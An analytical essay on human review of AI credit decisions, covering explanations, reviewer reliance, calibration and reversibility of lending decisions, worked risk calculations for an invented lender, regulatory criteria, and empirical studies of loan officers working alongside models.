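If people fail to question a model because they don't know what a sensible rule looks like, expert knowledge should help. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, tested this with a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals invest in other people's loans. Non-experts chose investments with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who also had access to knowledge gathered from experts relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and trusted it less, but their overall investing performance was no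 better.

Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same investing experiment, with 60 participants. Some had the expert knowledge on a separate screen, some had it built into the assistant, and some had none. The thesis reports the same drop in reliance on wrong advice, but it also reports that task performance improved. The performance results may differ because performance was measured differently. With 60 people in three groups, either result could easily fail to replicate.

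Even if investors really do rely less on bad advice, their returns may not improve. Investors who trust the assistant less may also reject good advice, and avoiding a bad loan helps only if they then pick a better one.

### Newer experiments disagree

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people eight loan requests to accept or reject. One group had no AI help, one saw the AI's prediction, and four saw the prediction with different explanations. The AI was wrong on three of the eight requests, but participants learned only that it had been 83% accurate in tests.

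Feature explanations based on SHAP did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.035, against a threshold of 0.01 set because the researchers were testing several hypotheses). The experiment also did not find the harm that the FCA's did. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each group had only about 48 people and the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the FCA's. The experiment also compared explanations with a different baseline and used the model's ordinary mistakes rather than flaws the researchers had built in.

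Counterfactual explanations looked more promising. They show changes to an application that would have reversed the prediction, such as a longer credit history. Their effect also narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.015), and direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, the benefit nearly vanished when the AI was right, so it seems to have come mostly from requests where the AI was wrong. This evidence is tentative, but the pattern makes some sense for flawed features, because a reviewer who learns that an applicant would have got the loan with a degree from a different college may start to question the rule.

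Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature explanations. As in the FCA experiment, the explanations people liked best were not the ones that seemed to help them most.

Evidence from hiring is closer to the FCA's result. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, had 218 people rate six job applicants using CVs and an AI's scores, three of which were 40% too low. Participants who got explanations gave ratings closer to these wrong scores than those who didn't, but explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. If a lender's model overestimates risk, explanations could similarly make its wrong rejections more persuasive.

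In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, explanations written by a language model helped people catch errors. On questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test, people with these explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, the highest rate of the four kinds of support. But explanations suit LSAT questions better than loan decisions, because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to find the faulty step in an argument and work out the answer, while a loan file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

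Written explanations don't bring this benefit in every task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that when people judged factual claims, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong advice, though they rated explanations as more helpful than none.

### Checking an entry and judging a rule

These results make more sense if reviewing a decision involves two separate tasks, checking an input against a record and judging whether the model's rule is sound. In the FCA experiment, more than nine in ten people could check the input correctly, and explanations helped a little. Far fewer could judge the rule, and explanations made them worse at it.

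To check an input, a reviewer needs the value the model used and an independent record of the correct value. The invented lender's software records parental-leave pay as no income, and an analyst who sees "income: 0" beside a payslip can spot the error in seconds. Equifax's fixed-date error was harder to catch because lenders received a finished score without the account ages used to calculate it.

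Bank staff are often in a weaker position than the FCA's participants, who knew their profile was true. For example, a credit file may show a debt collection that the applicant denies, and the analyst may not know whether the record is correct.

A rule is harder to judge because every entry in the file may be correct. Suppose the invented lender's model gives debt collections twice the proper weight. For an applicant with one confirmed collection, the model predicts an 18% risk when the true risk is 10%. The analyst may feel that 18% is too high but has nothing in the file to compare it with. The lender also has no repayment records for such applicants, because it rejects them for being above its risk cutoff.

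People can use common sense to catch an extreme rule. Most people in the FCA experiment objected when the algorithm refused someone earning £180,000 over a single debt collection. But a rule that overstates risk by a few percentage points rarely produces a case this striking.

Reading several files together can reveal patterns that are not visible in a single file. At the invented lender, parents on leave make up 3% of applicants but 300 of the 1,300 refusals, or 23%. An analyst who reads 20 randomly chosen refusals will find four or five of these parents on average, without waiting for any loans to mature.

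A lender can use such a pattern to decide what to check, even though it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. In this case, checking a few payslips would reveal the error. If the entries were all correct, the lender would still need repayment records to test the rule itself.

The model's formula is also more useful for examining the model than for deciding a case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms. Their participants had the same formula but used it to price one apartment at a time.

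A lender could therefore show its case reviewers the values the model used alongside the original documents, ask them for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and warn them about unusual applications. It could give model validators the full formula and batches of refused files. The experiments give some support for the suggestions for case reviewers, though the participants were mostly lay people. The argument for batches is based on arithmetic, because neither the FCA researchers nor Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked anyone to find a faulty rule by comparing files.

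## Reversibility and how much overconfidence is acceptable

When reviewers miss a flaw before a decision, the lender may still be able to correct the decision afterwards. Reversibility is how fully, how soon and at what cost someone can undo a decision's effects. A lender can accept a somewhat overconfident model if it reliably undoes its mistakes, but it needs a larger margin for error if it rarely does.

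### Three tests of reversibility

How reversible a lending decision is depends on whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone will learn in time that it needs undoing, and what harm remains afterwards.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Will anyone learn in time? | What harm remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Yes, by approving the loan | Rarely | A missed purchase, or a dearer loan elsewhere |
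| Fixed-term loan | Only in part, once the money is paid out | After missed payments, often months later | The unrecovered debt and the borrower's damaged record |
| Credit line | Yes, for the unused part | Sometimes, from spending and payments | Money the customer has already drawn |
| Interest rate set too high | Yes, with a lower rate and a refund | Rarely from one loan | Hardship or default that the higher payments caused |
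| Repossession | Until the lender sells the car or house | Often quickly, because the borrower protests | A lost home, or a lost job for want of a car |
| Model change | Yes, by restoring the old version | After months of loans | Every loan and refusal made in the meantime |

The invented lender in the earlier example could restore its old model in a day, but it needed 13 months to find out that the new one was faulty. By then it had made about 28,000 loans, and restoring the old model would not have undone any of them.

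Overcharging is also hard to notice, because a loan looks successful when the borrower pays too much interest but never misses a payment. Only a comparison across many loans reveals the problem, as when the audit of a US online platform found higher returns on loans to women.

### Rejections that nobody appeals

A lender may never learn that a rejection was a mistake, even though rejections are in principle the easiest of these decisions to undo. The lender never sees how a refused applicant would have repaid, so it depends on the applicant to notice the mistake, and the applicant may have no reason to suspect one.

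Suppose the invented lender's software records the income of a parent on leave as zero. The rejection letter gives "affordability" as the reason. Money is tighter than usual, so the parent finds this plausible and borrows from a more expensive lender. The parent could have appealed at any time and would probably have won.

An appeals process reverses a wrong rejection only if the applicant suspects a mistake, files an appeal and convinces the reviewer. Suppose 20% of wrongly rejected applicants suspect a mistake, half of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. The lender then reverses 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of its wrong rejections. With perfect reviewers it would still reverse only 10%. If the rejection letter listed the values the model used, and 80% of these applicants spotted the mistake, the lender would reverse 20% with the same reviewers. These percentages are invented, but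 the FCA experiment gives some support for listing the values, since most participants caught a wrong entry when they could see it.

Listing the values does little to help applicants when every entry is correct, as with a wrongly weighted feature or Equifax's fixed-date error. Applicants who find nothing wrong might even be less likely to appeal.

A lender can also reverse wrong rejections without waiting for appeals. Once it finds a fault, it can rescore everyone it refused while the faulty version was running, if it kept their applications, and invite those who now pass to apply again. But some will no longer need the loan, or will have lost the flat they wanted it for.

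### Overconfident probabilities and overconfident recommendations

A model that predicts a 10% default rate when the actual rate is 15% gives an overconfident probability. A recommendation can be overconfident even when the probability behind it is right.

Suppose an applicant has a 15% risk of default and the model predicts this correctly. At the invented lender, the loan has an expected profit of 100, so the system correctly shows a green light. Then bad debts become harder to recover, and a default costs 8,000 instead of 5,000. The break-even risk falls from 16.7% to 1,000 / 9,000, or 11.1%, and the same loan now has an expected loss of 350. If nobody lowers the cutoff, the system will wrongly keep showing a green light, even though its risk estimate is as accurate as before.

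Language models can show a similar gap between their stated confidence and their decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on exam questions that they could decline to answer, with varying penalties for mistakes. A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is small and decline when it is large. The models' stated confidence correctly stayed about the same as the penalty changed, but they failed to decline when that confidence was too low to justify the risk.

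Probabilities and recommendations need separate corrections. To correct probabilities, a lender recalibrates the model by comparing past predictions with outcomes and adjusting its output to match. To correct recommendations, the lender recalculates the cutoff from current costs. *CredWise* (2026) describes a loan system that separates these steps. A fitted curve converts the raw output of boosted trees into a calibrated probability, and the system then applies a cutoff of 23%. The curve changes the probabilities but not how applicants rank by risk.

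*CredWise* also labels every risk from 15% to 30% as "medium". A reviewer who sees only that label can't tell whether the applicant is above or below the cutoff. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* recommends recalibrating a model before it goes live, because wrong probabilities distort prices and the risk bands that reviewers see. In its tests, setting the cutoff from an explicit ratio of costs appeared to matter more than choosing among several strong models.

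### How much understated risk a lender can tolerate

An approval remains the right decision as long as the applicant's true risk is below the break-even point. The lender can therefore tolerate an error on that loan as large as the gap between the predicted risk and the break-even point. The following calculation uses invented figures to illustrate how this gap depends on reversibility. It is not a rule that lenders or regulators use.

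Let G be the gain on a repaid loan and L the loss on a default. Suppose the lender catches a failing loan in time with chance d, and then saves a share r of the loss, for example by rescheduling the payments or freezing a credit line. On average it saves dr of the loss, so a default costs L(1 − dr). The lender breaks even when

(1 − p) × G = p × L(1 − dr)

which gives a break-even risk of

p = G / (G + L(1 − dr))

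The table uses the invented lender's figures, G = 1,000 and L = 5,000, and a loan that the model scores at 12%.

| Chance of catching a failing loan (d) | Share of loss saved (r) | Break-even risk | Tolerable understatement of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 16.7% | 4.7 points |
| 5% | 60% | 17.1% | 5.1 points |
| 5% | 100% | 17.4% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 60% | 22.2% | 10.2 points |
| 100% | 60% | 33.3% | 21.3 points |

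Reversibility adds little tolerance for overconfidence when most errors go undetected. Catching half of the failing loans more than doubles the tolerance, but catching one in twenty adds less than half a point. Even avoiding the whole loss on those few loans would add only 0.7 points.

Suppose the model is overconfident by the same proportion as in the example of 10% and 15%, so that loans with a predicted default rate of 12% really default 18% of the time. Without any reversal, the lender loses an average of 80 on each of these loans. If it catches half of the failing loans and saves 60% of the loss on each, it gains an average of 190 per loan. If it catches only 5% of them, it loses an average of 53 per loan.

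The calculation overstates the benefit of reversal in some ways. For example, a lender that watches for failing loans will also restrict some that would have recovered. If it restricts one good loan in ten, at a cost of 500 each, the tolerance at d = 50% and r = 60% falls from 10.2 points to 9.3.

The chance of catching a failing loan may also be lowest for the loans the model got wrong. If the lender monitors borrowers with the same features it used to approve them, a flaw that hid the risk at approval may keep hiding it. The lender should therefore estimate d from loans whose risk it underestimated, rather than from all failing loans.

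A lender can also use up the extra margin for error by making riskier loans. If it catches half of its failing loans, it might raise its cutoff to 22.2%, which makes sense if its probabilities are accurate. But a loan at the new cutoff has no margin for error.

Even tolerable overconfidence can leave a lender with much less profit than it expected. A loan scored at 12% risk has an expected profit of 280 without reversal, but only 40 if its true risk is 16%. The lender was still right to approve the loan, but it may have charged too little and will lose much of its profit if the error affects the whole loan book.

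### The same calculation for rejections

With rejections, the dangerous error is overstating risk. The hypothetical lender's figures leave a wide margin for this error. If the model estimates an applicant's default risk at 35%, the true risk could be 18.3 percentage points lower before the lender would have made more money by approving the loan.

That leaves out the applicant's loss. Suppose a refused applicant who would have repaid loses 1,000, perhaps in extra interest on a worse loan. A wrong rejection then costs the two of them W = 2,000 together. If appeals or rescoring catch it in time with chance d and restore a share r of the loss, rejecting breaks even when

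(1 − p) × W(1 − dr) = p × L

or at a risk of

p = W(1 − dr) / (W(1 − dr) + L)

| Chance of catching a wrong rejection (d) | Share of loss restored (r) | Break-even risk | Tolerable overstatement at a predicted 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 28.6% | 6.4 points |
| 5% | 60% | 28.0% | 7.0 points |
| 50% | 60% | 21.9% | 13.1 points |

Counting the applicant's loss cuts the tolerable error from 18.3 points to 6.4. An appeals process that catches 5% of wrong rejections restores hardly any of the difference. These figures overstate the benefit of appeals because they assume that everyone who wins an appeal repays the loan. In practice, reviewers will also approve some applicants who default.

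Counting the applicant's interests doesn't always favour approval, because borrowers lose from defaults too. If a default costs the borrower 1,000 in fees and worse credit, the break-even risk without appeals falls from 28.6% to 25%.

Even with better calibration, a lender that answers only for its own profit will refuse some loans that would benefit the lender and the applicant combined. In this calculation, lending to an applicant with an 18% risk of default costs the lender 80 on average, but the two together would gain from the loan.

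### Keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general argument for choices that can be undone in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They compared developing a natural area with preserving it. A decision-maker who preserves the area can still develop it later, after learning more about its value, but can't restore it once it is developed. Preservation therefore has an extra value, now called option value, even if the decision-maker doesn't mind risk.

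Lenders face similar choices. Suppose a broker offers the invented lender 1,000 loans to a new group of customers now and another 1,000 in 13 months. The lender thinks the group's default risk is equally likely to be 10% or 26%. At the average of 18%, the lender expects to lose 80 per loan, or 160,000 if it commits to both batches.

If the lender can stop after the first batch, it still expects to lose 80,000 on that batch, but it then knows the risk before deciding on the second. If the risk is 10%, the second batch earns 400,000, and if it is 26%, the lender declines. The second batch is therefore worth 200,000 on average. The expected profit over both batches is 120,000, which is 280,000 more than if the lender could not stop.

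All of the value of the right to stop comes from learning how the first loans perform. If the broker wanted an answer after three months, hardly any of those loans would have defaulted yet, so the right to stop would be worth very little.

A lender that refuses everyone in a group can still lend to them later, but it learns nothing about how they would repay. This differs from Arrow and Fisher's case, where information about the land's value can arrive while the land stays untouched. A small first loan or a low credit limit is often the better way to keep options open, because it limits the loss and produces at least some evidence.

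The argument is weaker when applied to one decision at a time, because many small, reversible errors can add up to lasting harm. Suppose a card company raises a customer's limit by 200 every month for two years. It could cancel each increase the next day, so none seems to need much scrutiny. But if the customer spends each increase, they end up owing 4,800 more, and cutting the limit won't remove that debt.

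Wrong rejections can add up too. If five lenders use the same faulty credit record and each has an independent 5% chance of discovering the error, there is a 77% chance that none of them does. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, warns that some risks appear only at group level, as when many investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm and make the market more volatile. A lender should therefore judge reversibility for the whole series of decisions as well as for each one.

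### How people respond to overconfident AI

Reviewers need to notice errors, so it matters whether they can tell that a model is too confident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to guess whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo, participants chose a city, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

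After ten practice photos without feedback, 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three possible answers. On the next 30 photos, people in this group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people with the well-calibrated AI. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the well-calibrated group.

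The participants had almost no chance of noticing that accuracy was 70% rather than the stated 80%. By the formula used for delayed defaults, telling the two apart takes about 137 cases with known outcomes, and the participants had ten cases with no outcomes. A loan officer is in much the same position during a new model's first months.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on the practice photos. The share who recognised the overconfidence rose to 74%. These participants followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, so their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly better than the 7.2 points without this help. Learning that the AI's stated confidence was too high also made them trust its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

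The experiment suggests that lenders should correct the probabilities before staff see them, which Li and colleagues also prefer. If that isn't possible, telling staff that a displayed 10% means about 15% would probably help more than a general warning that the model is overconfident. The experiment didn't test such a conversion, and it used photos of cities, where the stakes are much lower than in lending.

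A reviewer's own confidence can also change. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%.

While people worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's. Their accuracy averaged 64% without help and did not change significantly over the three rounds. Someone who is right 64% of the time but becomes 80% sure is overconfident, even though the AI was not. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched.

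Immediate feedback weakened the effect. By the last round, the confidence of people who got feedback was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Without feedback, the change persisted after people stopped working with the AI. Loan officers get no immediate feedback on defaults, so their confidence may be especially likely to shift toward a model's. If so, their agreement with the model is weaker evidence that the model is right.

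Trust also affects whether people follow bad advice and reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed simulated patients with an AI's help and rated their trust in it after each case. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

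The researchers then had the AI give reasons why it might be wrong when trust was high, and reasons in its favour when trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20% across the medical task and a set of science questions. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance.

A bank would find this hard to copy. The doctors learned the correct diagnosis after every case, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's actual record. A loan officer's trust may instead depend on how plausible the recommendations look. The method also relied on people reporting their trust, because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone.

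### Warning the reviewer or withholding the estimate

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a lender's software could alert employees to uncertain predictions in UK consumer credit. In selective abstention, the system withholds the prediction and the employee decides without it. In selective friction, the employee sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. The yellow light at the German banks is closer to abstention, since the system gives no clear recommendation.

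Groups with thin or patchy credit histories tend to get more uncertain predictions. If the system withholds these predictions, people in those groups wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue, on legal grounds and without an experiment, that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

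A lender could defend withholding the prediction as a proportionate way to reduce wrong decisions, but it would have to explain why a less harmful measure, such as recalibrating the model or adding a warning, would not be enough. A warning is easier to defend because it keeps all applicants in the same process and lets the reviewer use whatever information the prediction still contains.

Warnings can also do harm. An officer may treat a warning as a reason to refuse someone whom the model rated as an acceptable risk. If officers do this more often to some groups, the warnings hurt the people they should protect. Officers may also start to ignore warnings if they see too many. Sargeant and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged, but that study was about bail judges.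 Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether warnings improve lending decisions.

Their measure of uncertainty would also need changing for many lenders. They use entropy, which for a predicted risk p is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when the risk is 50%. This suits a model that predicts default whenever the risk is above 50%, as theirs does. At the invented lender, where the cutoff is 16.7%, an applicant at 40% has an entropy of 0.97 and would probably get a flag, although the case for rejection is clear. An applicant at 16%, just below the cutoff, has an entropy of only 0.63. This lender should instead flag predictions close to its cutoff.

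Neither kind of flag catches a confident mistake, such as when the model gives a risky applicant a 5% chance of default. Sargeant and colleagues assume that the model is well calibrated overall but not necessarily within each group, so these mistakes could be concentrated in particular groups.

### Language models as judges of credit

Language models add to the problem because they can produce a probability for any application, even if no one has compared their estimates with real defaults. The banks in the ECB workshops did not use language models for scoring, and there is little evidence on how well calibrated their estimates would be.

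Some of the research tests how well models rank applicants rather than how accurate their probabilities are. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), three language models with no training on the task ranked loan applicants with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for boosted trees. A model can rank applicants perfectly and still get every probability wrong, for example by halving them all. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which tested language models on financial data, left standard calibration measures to future work.

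*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined the calibration of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on 31 datasets. Both gave poorly calibrated risk scores, which were often too high or too low across the whole range. A lender could correct this consistent error if it had enough repayment records. The scores still often helped identify the predictions most likely to be wrong, especially on tasks the models did well. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

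*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so a single real loan can't show whether 12% was the right estimate. The researchers therefore invented companies with an exact rule for default, hid some of the facts and put the rest into short credit memos. One memo describes a healthcare company in a shrinking economy, with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers that provide 81% of its revenue. The company's exact probability of default within a year is 12.3%.

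In each of three runs, sixteen models saw 25 example memos with their outcomes and then estimated the risk in 300 new ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities, and more expensive models were not consistently better. In a separate test of two models with up to 50 examples, both improved on credit risk as they saw more.

The benchmark scores errors by KL divergence, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones but not in which direction. If the true risk is 12%, an estimate of 6% scores 0.025 and an estimate of 20% scores 0.023, where zero is perfect. The scores are almost equal, but the first estimate leads the invented lender to a correct approval and the second to a wrong rejection. A lender therefore can't learn from the results whether to expect too many approvals or too many refusals. The memos also describe simulated companies, not consumers.

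*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same is true in lending, the models' confidence would be least reliable for the difficult applications that most need review.

A language model that only summarises an application may still describe the risk in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that most models did this poorly. GPT-5.4 was an exception, scoring 0.96 for calibration when describing how likely an event is, but no model scored above 0.40 when describing how uncertain an estimate was. A summary that calls default "unlikely" may therefore give an analyst a fair idea of the risk but a poor idea of how far to trust the estimate.

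### Reversibility as a legal criterion

Article 7 of the EU AI Act sets out the criteria the European Commission must consider before adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list, which already includes assessing people's creditworthiness. One criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible.

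Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so the Commission could not treat a discriminatory refusal as easily reversible just because the applicant could appeal. This is less clear for a refusal caused by a mistyped income, because there is no general right to a loan.

The Commission must also consider whether a person can override the system, whether the people affected can realistically opt out, how much power they have compared with the organisation using it, and what legal remedies already exist, apart from claims for damages. It applies the same criteria when it considers removing a use from the list. These criteria guide decisions about whole categories of AI and don't set how much overconfidence a lender should accept.

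Singapore's framework is flexible guidance addressed directly to organisations. PDPC suggests that they choose the degree of human involvement based on the probability and severity of harm. In its example, an online shop can recommend food products without human involvement because a bad recommendation does little harm. In a footnote, PDPC adds that organisations may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether people can obtain recourse.

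Reversibility is more prominent in Singapore's guidance on AI agents, which can plan and act on their own. The government launched this framework on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions", and regular audits of human oversight.

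A lender following this advice would clearly require human approval before an agent repossessed a car. It might let the agent reject loan applications without it, because applicants can appeal. But if only one wrong rejection in twenty is reversed, the lender should treat rejections as largely irreversible and at least have someone regularly check batches of them.

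## Whether human review improves lending decisions

Having a person approve or check rejections is worthwhile only if the lender then decides better than it would by following the model alone. The argument for case review has four premises:

1. The reviewer knows something relevant that the model doesn't.
2. The reviewer can tell when the model is wrong.
3. The reviewer has a reason to act on this.
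4. The reviewer's own mistakes don't cost more than the ones they correct.

Review can fail if any one of these is false. For example, an analyst may learn that a shop is about to lose its lease, but approve the loan anyway to meet a monthly target.

### What reviewers know that the model doesn't

Loan officers often have soft information, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments, that is hard to turn into a feature. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what this information was worth to a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the company's lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge more to make up for high risks, and it wanted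 to lend to a wider range of businesses.

The AI system now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9% of them. On average, officers set credit limits 27% higher than the AI recommended, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and lent for 25 months instead of 17. The researchers estimate an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. The officers' average contribution to profit was 0.209% of the amount lent, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The officers reduced the profit on about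 43% of loans.

Loan officers contributed more when they recorded soft information, such as one officer's note that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Their contribution was about 0.46 points higher when their notes mentioned family support, and about 0.44 points higher when they explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. These are only correlations, and an officer who has already decided to lend more than the AI recommended may write more to justify it.

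The average gain is also uncertain, because nobody knows how these borrowers would have behaved on the AI's terms. The researchers assumed that the risk of default would have been the same, even for loans the AI would have refused. Their estimate therefore doesn't count any losses the AI would have prevented. The company has few such losses, because it recovers almost all the money it lends, partly by contacting borrowers' relatives and business associates to shame them into paying. When nearly everyone repays, larger loans usually earn more, and the officers contributed mainly through loan size. But profits rose by only 9% while credit limits rose by 27%. A lender with limited funds, or one that, like the invented lender, loses 5,000 on every default, might have done better by following the AI.

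Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping rejected applications, so the researchers could not study them or learn how those applicants would have repaid. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because officers rarely refuse anyone the AI accepts, so the missing applications are ones that both refused. But the study can't show how many good customers both turned away.

The value of private knowledge depends on how much information the model already uses. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that sold goods on credit. The suppliers subscribed to a platform whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider that let them adjust the limit to reflect what they knew. The others saw only the recommendation, although many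 already departed from it to some extent. The experiment therefore compared suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less, rather than people with a machine.

Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the comparison group. They made a few large increases and many small cuts, and didn't give more credit in total. Over the next three months, their customers' payments and credit scores improved more than those of the comparison group's customers. The improvement in credit risk appeared only among private companies with neither public accounts nor social media pages. The suppliers' notes suggest where their extra knowledge came from. According to one note, a customer promised to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go".

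When several suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risk but more orders. A supplier might reasonably accept the worse risk to sell more goods, but a bank that only lends money has no goods to sell.

Costello and colleagues could learn more about refused borrowers than most researchers can, because the platform collects payment records from many suppliers. If one supplier cuts off a customer, others may still report how that customer pays. But the main results are for each supplier's customers as a group, so they don't show how often a supplier wrongly cut someone off. Three months is also much too short to judge most bank loans. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

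Human review may also improve loan pricing. LendingClub, a large US lending platform, randomly selected some borrowers for staff to verify, even when its rules didn't require it. *Second Opinions*, by Woo, Kim and Ryu, uses the platform's data from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Those whom staff had verified paid significantly higher interest rates, and the increases together with the algorithm's own rate predicted defaults better than that rate alone.

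A higher interest rate can itself cause defaults by making payments harder to afford. To check for this, the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding, which should have changed rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They concluded that staff had mostly recognised borrowers who were already riskier.

Woo and colleagues think people and the algorithm had the same information and processed it differently. But verification may have given staff new facts, such as proof of income. If so, a lender could get much of the benefit by checking more documents and feeding the results to its model. The default data cover only people who got loans, so they can show that staff priced risk better, but not whether staff would have refused the right applicants.

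### Telling when the model is wrong

Reviewers did badly in an experiment that gave them no information beyond what the model had. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes this study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In February 2023, the researchers lent each of 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. The loan tripled in value, and each borrower could return any amount from zero to 300 units. The borrowers also did sums for five minutes.

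That summer, 1,411 banking and human resources (HR) professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and picked one person from each. The 705 bankers chose whom to lend to and earned what one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The HR staff chose whom to hire to do the sums and earned more if the person they chose did well.

Some professionals decided alone, and others got recommendations from one of two models. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed a grade for each feature and an overall grade for each applicant.

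| Average amount returned per 100 lent | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| By borrowers the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

With or without AI, the bankers did no better than if they had chosen at random. Following the generic model would have raised their profit from about 10 to about 20 per 100 lent. The HR staff also gained nothing from having a model.

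Every applicant had decided how much to repay before the bankers chose, so the researchers knew the outcomes for rejected applicants too and could make this comparison. But the models' advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people whom the professionals later judged and didn't test them on anyone else. The generic lending model's 92% accuracy seems suspiciously high for predicting people's generosity from six personal characteristics.

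The Joint Research Centre's accounts of how often the professionals followed the AI's advice seem to conflict. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) says they "largely ignored AI advice", but a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, says participants followed it in 55% of cases. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) says people were "just as likely to follow" advice from either kind of AI.

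According to the full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the 55% is how often participants chose the better-rated applicant when the AI's recommendation was strongest. Choosing at random would give 50%, so participants behaved much as if they had followed the AI in one case out of ten and chosen at random in the rest. They largely ignored both models, and to about the same degree. The abstract is misleading only in applying the 55% to all cases. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the fair model more often, but both models had so little influence that there was not much room for a difference.

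By design, the models used only the facts that participants could see, so the professionals had no private information to contribute. The result suggests that experience in banking is a poor substitute for such information, but it doesn't show that loan officers would do as badly after a 30-minute meeting with an applicant.

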